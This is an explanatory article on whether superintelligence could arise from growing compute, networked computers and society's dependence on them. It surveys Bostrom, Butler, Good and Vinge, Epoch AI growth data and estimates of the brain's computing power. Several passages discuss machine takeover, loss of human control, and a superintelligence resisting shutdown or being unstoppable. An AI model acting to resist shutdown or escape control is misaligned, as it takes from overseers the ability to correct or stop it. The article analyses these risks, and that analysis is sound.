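# Whether superintelligence could arise from hardware growth, networked computers and dependence on infrastructure

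## The claim, its origins and the terms it uses

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No machine had met this definition by December 2026. One of the older arguments that machines will become superintelligent is that computing power keeps growing, networks connect more and more computers, and society relies on those computers too heavily to switch them off. Some people who hold this view also think a machine takeover, in which humans lose control over society's future to AI systems suddenly or gradually, is more likely to end human control than nuclear war, pandemics or natural disasters.

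A chess program that beats every human player does not meet this definition, because chess is only one domain. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gave an earlier version, which required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence would be made of, and named "an ensemble of networked computers" as one possibility. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. They accomplish things that no single person could, but do worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By the same test, the internet is not a superintelligence merely because people get a great deal done through it.

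### The four claims in the argument

The argument contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Computing power will keep growing.
2. That growth will yield superintelligence.
3. Computer networks can supply the computing power that a superintelligence needs, or can form one themselves.
4. Dependence on computers will prevent people from shutting such a system down.

The claim about growth concerns chips, factories, electricity and money, and measurements can settle much of it. It could be true even if the claim about superintelligence is false, because a faster computer running the same payroll program just produces the same payslips sooner. Software has to turn the extra operations into ability, and Bostrom argued in 1998 that superintelligence would need both the hardware and the software. A better method can also reach the same ability with less computing.

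The claim about networks has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the modest version, people deliberately pool many machines to run a program that somebody has written, using the network as one large computer. Bostrom described a 1990s project of this kind that aimed to reach 10 trillion operations per second by having a hundred thousand volunteers install a screen saver. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion. He noted that the approach worked best for jobs that split easily into independent pieces, such as trying every possible key to a code. In the bolder version, nobody writes the program, and intelligence appears in the network as a by-product of the connections.

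Dependence affects whether people could stop a superintelligence, not whether one could arise, and it can exist without a superintelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "passive loss of control" for a scenario in which the broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance. That definition does not require the AI to be cleverer than people. A superintelligence might also run in a single building that no essential service relied on. Dependence would not then protect it from shutdown, though it might resist by other means.

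The further claim that machine takeover is *more likely* than nuclear war or a pandemic depends on all four of these and more. Either the system would have to act against human control or people would have to hand control over, and attempts to prevent this would have to fail. The comparison also requires estimates of how likely the other catastrophes are to produce the same outcome over the same period, since a nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity and still leave the survivors in control of their own affairs.

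A chain of claims can be much less likely to hold than any single claim in it. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the four claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. If the resulting system then has an even chance of taking control, the chance of takeover by this route is about 20 per cent. Other routes, such as a sudden improvement in software on modest hardware, would add to the total.

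### Where the argument comes from

Dependence is the oldest part of the claim. The English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, described it in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a satirical letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, signed Cellarius. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals or plants, and said humans were breeding their own successors. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was already impossible, people had "raised a race of beings whom it is beyond our power to destroy".

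Butler reused the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. One chapter, *The Book of the Machines*, reproduces a treatise by an imaginary scholar who fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any machine then in existence. The scholar supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years and that machines have made their great advances in the last thousand. This argument from growth predates the microchip by about a century and rests on analogy, without measurements.

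In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

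The word "unquestionably" is the weakest part of Good's argument. His definition implies that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much. If every generation is 10 per cent better than its predecessor, ability grows without limit. If the gains halve each time, to 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent and there is no explosion. Which pattern holds depends on whether better designers find improvements faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find.

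Good relied much less on hardware growth than later writers did. He did think it fairly probable that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. He also expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once as in the brain, and suggested linking its artificial neurons with tiny short-range radios. This network would be inside a single machine that engineers built on purpose. He opened by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, and although he conceded that it might make the human race redundant, warning was not his main aim. He thought the machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, but it was not.

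The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge joined hardware growth and networks in one forecast, at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, that "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity;
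- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge wrote that the first three routes depend "in large part on improvements in computer hardware", and in notes to a later reprint he added that the biological route does too, indirectly. Largely because hardware had improved at a steady pace for decades, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but four years remain until 2030.

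In that forecast, hardware growth sets only the earliest plausible date for human-level machines, and somebody still has to find the right program. Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect such machines before hardware matched the brain, and he expected the software to take many false starts after that. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware in 1993 fell enormously short of the brain, and progress might level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. The result would be very powerful computers, but nothing would "wake up".

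Vinge wrote only briefly about networks and gave no mechanism. The network in his list includes its human users, who supply much of the intelligence from the start. His example was Usenet, a system of online discussion groups, whose "group mind" he credited with helping administrators keep computers running. He placed this route under "intelligence amplification", the strengthening of human thought by machines, and suspected that the internet might reach superintelligence before anything else did. The idea that unattended computers could start to think is different and stronger. Vinge came close to it only in a remark that, if networked chips spread into enough everyday objects, "our artifacts as a whole" might seem to have woken suddenly.

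Vinge was pessimistic about stopping the process because of rivalry, not dependence. He argued that automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first. People who now combine growth, networks and dependence in one argument are therefore joining Vinge's forecast to Butler's worry about dependence, and often adding Good's intelligence explosion.

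### Terms

Compute is the amount of computation available or used, whatever chips supply it. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with decimals. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national competition in AI, gives the example of a chip that performs one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) every second, and therefore 86,400 petaFLOP in a day of 86,400 seconds. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand chips would reach the same total in 1,000 days, at a tenth of the speed. Many authors write "FLOPS" for FLOP per second, which causes frequent mistakes because it looks like the plural of FLOP.

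Most current AI models are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of connected nodes. Numbers called parameters set the strength of those connections, which determines how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has many billions of parameters. Training adjusts them to improve the model's performance. A language model first trains on text by predicting what comes next. The training software measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, then repeats the cycle a great many times. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question.

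Developers can use extra compute to train a larger model or to let a finished model work longer on each problem. Bengio and colleagues credit the second approach with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A FLOP count measures the amount of computation, so it indicates capability only indirectly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses total training compute as a proxy for what a model might be able to do, but acknowledges that better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given capability.

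Two further quantities matter for computers on a network: bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, and latency, the delay before a message arrives. Copying a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes about 27 minutes over a home connection of one gigabit per second, and under two seconds with a thousand times the bandwidth. Adding cables does not reduce latency in the same way. Light in optical fibre covers roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal between computers 10,000 kilometres apart needs at least a twentieth of a second each way. Chips that must constantly exchange results spend much of their time waiting if bandwidth is low or latency is high. Every large AI model already trains on thousands of connected chips, but networks differ in how far apart the chips are, who owns them and how good the links are.

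An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with software tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition the ability to plan, adapt when outcomes are uncertain and work with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating tasks to other agents. A model that only answers a question is not an agent, but it becomes one when given a web browser, a budget and an instruction to organise a conference.

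### Three senses of "arise"

An organisation could build a superintelligence on purpose, choosing the goal, paying for the compute and tracking progress towards it. This is how people usually picture an AI project, and the evidence for it comes from developers' spending and the abilities of their successive models.

Superintelligence could also arrive sooner than its builders expected, if they set out to make a more capable system and got one far more capable than they had planned. Vinge thought the triggering event would probably be a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and imagined one of them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. Current research calls smaller surprises emergent capabilities, which Bengio and colleagues define as abilities that appear unexpectedly during training and are hard to predict even with full information about the set-up.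 Examples of these do not establish that a system could unexpectedly jump past human performance in virtually all domains, which would be a much larger surprise.

In the remaining sense, a superintelligence forms unintentionally among machines that their owners connected for other reasons, without anyone training it or setting it a goal. For this to be credible, someone would have to identify a process that turns computers doing unrelated jobs into a single system with general abilities, since large numbers of computers and cables do not do this on their own.

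People often cite evidence for one sense of the claim in support of another. When a laboratory trains a model that solves a famous problem, that is evidence that deliberate construction works, but not that the internet might become intelligent without anyone intending it. The senses also differ in how easily someone could stop the system. People who build it deliberately can decide in advance when to halt. Builders who are surprised by their own system may notice too late, but they still know which machines it was running on when they started it. If a mind formed unintentionally across many owners' computers, there might be no operator with the authority to stop it, and perhaps nobody looking for it.

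## How fast computing power is growing

Every common measure of computing power is growing quickly, but some double every few years and others every few months. Five are easy to confuse: transistor density (the subject of Moore's law), the computing power that a dollar buys, the world's stock of AI chips, the size of the largest computing site, and the compute used in the largest training run. Most of the recent measurements come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. It estimates chip sales from company accounts, and the size of data centres (buildings full of computers) from satellite images and permits.

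The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and its related analyses, except the rate for transistor density, which is derived from Nvidia's published chip specifications.

| Quantity | Latest growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 2020 to 2024 | about 1.2× | about 4 years |
| Computing power per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
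| AI computing power sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| World stock of AI computing power, in 2025 | about 3× | 7 to 8 months |
| Largest single site, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

### Transistors and prices

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, which became known as Moore's law. More transistors allow more arithmetic units on each chip, but the law doesn't cover how many chips people will buy.

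Transistor density now grows more slowly than Moore forecast. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, put 54 billion transistors on its A100 chip in 2020. Its Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion, nearly four times as many, but it uses two pieces of silicon that are each about as large as the A100. Each piece holds about 104 billion, so density did not quite double in four years.

Chip speed has grown faster than transistor density because designers have other ways to make chips faster. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed on 16-bit numbers rose 36 per cent a year, and credited rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Neural networks also tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so chips can use 8-bit numbers and perform about twice as many operations per second as with 16-bit ones.

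Computing power per dollar has grown faster still, by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI measured this by dividing the combined rated performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew at only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A comparison of two Nvidia chips over nine years also gives average growth of about 49 per cent a year. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power.

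These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, and real programs run slower. They can also understate progress at particular tasks. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the amount of work the world's chips could do running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Chips differ so much in computing power that analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022 that can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, triple the total a year earlier. Chips take months to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter, or about 12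 million if it is two.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, Epoch AI found in October 2026. That is down from about 6 times in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, as the accounts behind the estimate did not yet include any sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Most of the increase came from shipping about 65 per cent more chips, and the rest from chips being more powerful.

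A quantity that grows 2.5-fold each year doubles about every nine months. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Here that is 0.693 ÷ 0.916, or 0.76 of a year. With fivefold yearly growth, the doubling time is 5.2 months.

The stock of computing power keeps growing even when annual purchases stop growing. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, buyers added about 13.3 million that year. If they added the same number every year after that, the stock would reach about 33 million at the end of 2026, 47 million in 2027 and 60 million in 2028. Its annual growth rate would fall from 200 per cent to 67, then 40, then 29, but the stock would still triple in those three years. Growth would end only when chips were retired as fast as they were added. If every chip lasted six years, the stock would level off at six years' worth of purchases,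 or about 80 million.

Computing power could therefore keep growing after chip sales levelled off, or even while they fell, as long as new chips entered service faster than old ones left it.

### The largest site and the largest training run

The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. It was equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that September, at Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, and had reached about 760,000 by late May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus site. Epoch AI fitted the trend to only ten record-setting observations. When its researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with plausible errors in the sizes and dates, most results showed computing power growing between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, which means doubling about every five to ten months.

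By November 2026 the record holder was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with an estimated 1.5 million. Epoch AI's researchers expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta plans to bring its Hyperion site to 3.7 million by January 2028. Single sites grow in jumps, so a year without a new record would be weak evidence of a slowdown. The largest site may not be the largest training system, because its owner may split the chips among several jobs or use them to serve customers.

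Training compute has grown fastest of all. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, meaning those among the five largest when they were released, has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6. Across notable AI models of every kind, it found that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010.

The largest known training runs grew by less than five times a year between 2025 and 2026. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2026, the highest estimate that Our World in Data reported from Epoch AI's database was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The record less than doubled in 14 months, while growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied it by about 6.5. Missing data may explain part of the gap, since about half of the notable models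 have no compute figure and many of those are the newest leading ones. But some leading developers also use less compute for training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 5 times a year is a good average since 2020, but may well be too high for 2026.

A chip shortage does not explain a slowdown in the growth of the largest training runs. Running at a third of its rated 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 could perform in about eleven days as many operations as were used to train GPT-6 Astra. Developers also need chips for experiments and serving users, so they never put all their computing power into one run.

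### More chips, better chips and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster ones or running them for longer. More chips have probably contributed most since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Based on published rates, the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Rahman estimates that chip speed grows by a factor of 1.36 a year. Multiplied together, these give 1.9, so the remaining factor of about 2.6 must come from more chips, along with lower-precision arithmetic and fuller use of each chip. By this rough breakdown, longer runs supply about a fifth of the growth, while Epoch AI puts their share at about a third, counting from 2018.

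Training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because methods and chips improve while a run is under way. If a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, starting earlier gives the run more time but locks in older methods and chips, which achieve less per hour. At some point, the developer loses more by missing improvements than it gains from an extra month of computation.

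If a run lasts *L* years, and methods and hardware together improve at a rate *r* per year, the value of the finished run is proportional to *L* × e^(−*rL*). Here *L* is the time spent computing and e^(−*rL*) is the penalty for starting early. The value is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that each year better algorithms make compute 3 times as effective and hardware gives 1.35 times as much compute for the same money. Together these give a 4.05-fold improvement a year, so *r* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40. The best length is therefore 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months.

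A small error in the length of a run makes little difference. With these figures, a run of six or twelve months achieves about 94 per cent as much as one of the best length. A two-year run achieves less than half as much as the best one, despite costing far more. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI puts the limit on run length at 6 to 14 months. It expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

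Faster progress in algorithms shortens the limit on the length of training runs. At 6 times a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the formula gives a limit of less than six months. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will lose a factor of about 1.4 a year. Growth of 5 times a year would drop to about 3.6 times unless developers spent more money to add chips faster.

### What could slow the growth

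Electricity is the most visible constraint. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing power doubles faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more with each watt. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, but only if the local grid can supply the power or they generate their own.

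The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from its earlier estimate of about 485 for 2025. According to Asianet Newsable, the outlook attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities. It also lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and the IEA does not expect all of them to go ahead.

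That projection allows less growth in computing power than the recent trend would produce. Three quarters of the increase is nearly 400 terawatt-hours. If AI facilities used about 100 terawatt-hours in 2025, an illustrative assumption, their consumption would rise about fivefold by 2030. At the rate Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, chips would do about 5.4 times as much computing per watt after five years. Together, these increases would let computing power grow about 27-fold, or slightly less than double each year. At the recent rate of 2.5 times a year, it would grow almost 100-fold. Either the IEA's projection is too low or the growth in AI computing power will slow well before 2030.

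Some bottlenecks in chip supply have little to do with Moore's law. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join them closely enough to work at full speed. Packaging and memory, not processors, limited production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Building more factories can relieve these shortages, but takes time. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

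Money is the harder limit over several years. In 2026, companies were on course to spend at a rate of nearly 1 trillion dollars a year on AI chips and data centres, almost 1 per cent of world output. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Three more years of growth at that pace would bring total annual spending to about 4.9 trillion dollars, close to 5 per cent of present world output. Epoch AI's researchers projected that capital spending at five of the largest companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings or outside finance.

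Leading AI developers have so far avoided part of this limit by taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If that difference continued, two developers that together held a fifth of the total would hold about two fifths after two and a half years and four fifths within five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total. Fourfold growth would then require total spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

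Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent, according to The Next Web. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

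Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, but they do not stop construction already under way. *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026) reported that spending on the buildings, excluding the computers inside, had risen 73 per cent in a year. In August, before share prices fell, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Because large sites take about two years to build, a cut in new projects at the end of 2026 would mostly affect the computing power available from late 2028.

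### How much comes from engineering and how much from spending

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. The cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and their compute by a factor of 5, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did a year earlier. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated with logarithms. Larger budgets account for about 78 per cent and cheaper computing for about 22 per cent.

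Growth in the computing power of chips sold worldwide is split more evenly between higher spending and better value for money. Sales of computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and computing power per dollar by a factor of 1.49, so spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7. This matches an independent figure, the 70 per cent yearly rise in the cloud companies' capital budgets. On a logarithmic scale, spending supplies about 56 per cent of the growth and better value for money about 44 per cent. Some of that better value reflects suppliers' profit margins and which chips buyers choose, so the share due to engineering is uncertain.

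Engineering gains are the more durable part of this growth because they do not depend on budgets rising every year. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and value for money kept improving by 49 per cent a year, the computing power bought each year would take nearly six years to grow tenfold. At the recent rate of 2.5 times a year, it would take two and a half years.

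## Whether matching the brain's computing power is enough

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so forecasters have long used it to guess how much computing power a machine would need to think as well as a person. Their estimates differ by factors of thousands. Supercomputers passed the lower estimates about twenty years ago without matching human intelligence.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

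A brain cell, or neuron, sends brief electrical pulses called spikes along a fibre that branches to thousands of other neurons. At each junction, or synapse, a spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to send a spike. The most common estimate of the brain's computing power multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second, then by the number of operations a computer needs to imitate the arrival of one spike.

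In 1998, Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together to be detectable above the brain's background noise.

The firing rate is the least reliable number in that calculation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used 0.1 to 1 spikes a second instead of 100. He cites a 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain consumes. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, his rates give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second. If each arriving spike only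 adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, a computer can imitate it with one addition, or one FLOP.

Real synapses are more complicated, and the brain also learns, so Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of the range allows 100 FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse, even at the highest estimate of how many arrive each second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

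The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed much more computation for each signal in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. As Carlsmith recounts, Kurzweil started from about 10¹⁶ signals a second and allowed 1,000 calculations for each, to capture how signals interact in a neuron's branches. This gave him an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second for simulating an individual personality. For matching what the brain does without copying a particular person, he had lower figures of 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, scaled up from computer models of hearing and of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain.

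In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec also scaled up from one part of the brain. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina took 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

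The result depends heavily on how one scales up. *Robot Predictions Evolution* gives Moravec's earlier estimate, scaled by the number of neurons, as 10¹³. The retina may also be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, and Carlsmith notes that some recent neural-network models of retinal cells point to higher figures. Moravec used chess as a check. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power he attributed to a brain. He argued that the two sides were evenly matched if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check is weak.

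Physics puts an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and the brain's 20 watts or so would be enough for roughly 10²² erasures a second at body temperature. The real figure is probably far lower. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. If that applied to everything the brain does, the limit would fall to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ bit operations a second, close to the estimates from counting synapses.

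All these figures estimate how much computing power would be enough with the right software, and a better design might need less. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which gives a sufficient number but not the minimum. Some neuroscientists also doubt that simple models of neurons capture everything that matters. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Computers are powerful enough to simulate so few cells, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

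### How many brains the world's chips could run

One Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* put the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. That is about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

| FLOP/s needed per brain | Brains per H100 | Brains on the world's AI chips |
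|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low) | 100 | 2 billion |
| 10¹⁵ (central) | 1 | 20 million |
| 10¹⁷ (high) | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| 10²¹ (Carlsmith's "unlikely" level) | 0.000001 | 20 |

The low and high estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. That is about how much the stock of computing power would grow in ten years if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

Memory limits could drastically reduce these numbers. Moravec assumed one byte of storage per synapse, or 10¹⁴ bytes for a brain. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one brain would take 1,250 of them. The world's stock could therefore hold about 16,000 brains, though it could do the arithmetic for 20 million. In 1998, Bostrom expected speed to be the bottleneck, because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. The H100 has less than a ten-thousandth as much memory relative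 to its speed. A system that thought differently from a brain might need far less memory, but it might also need a different amount of arithmetic.

Older forecasts are a better reason not to read much into the table. Bostrom correctly predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach Moravec's 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, and his own 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ in 2005, and Japan's Fugaku had reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2020. He also guessed that neuroscientists might know enough by about 2012 for programmers to reproduce the brain's basic principles, but that did not happen. In a 2008 postscript, he noted no major breakthrough in general AI and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50 per cent.

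A machine that equalled one person would not meet the definition of superintelligence. Bostrom argued that it would be a short step from there, because faster chips would let the same program think faster and a skill that one machine had learned could be copied to all the others. A machine that was only faster would still make the same mistakes, though it would have time to catch more of them.

### Running a mind and training one

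Training a model takes far more compute than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A computer powerful enough to run a mind may therefore have far too little computing power to train one.

By Moravec's estimate, Blue Gene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, had more than enough computing power to run a brain. But in a year at full speed it could perform only about 8 × 10²¹ operations, while OpenAI used about 10²³ to train GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020. Blue Gene/L would have needed roughly twelve years to complete that training, and GPT-3 was still far from human ability in most fields.

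People need training too. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 32. GPT-6 Astra's training run used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly a thousand times as many. Current methods may get less out of each operation than a brain does. But a baby also starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which the 10²⁴ figure doesn't include.

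### The biological anchors forecast

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to use such comparisons to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. The term means AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, which is a looser standard than superintelligence. For each future year, she estimated how much compute a developer would need to train such a system and how much one could afford, then calculated the probability that the affordable amount would be enough.

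Cotra estimated the requirement using several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The medians below come from Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her forecast and assume the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A neural network with the brain's computing power | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
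| All the brain activity in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all of these estimates were far too low. The lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple sum above, largely because she expected human engineers to be less efficient than nature. The neural-network anchor covers a wide range because nobody knew how long a system must act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second, while one that runs a research programme might get none for years.

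Cotra then assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. Her model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

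Effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by gains from better methods, has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared her forecast with later data. Her assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual figure was 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and prices, although she left out the growing length of training runs. Her main error was assuming that better methods would make compute 1.3 times as effective each year, when they made it about 3 times as effective. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

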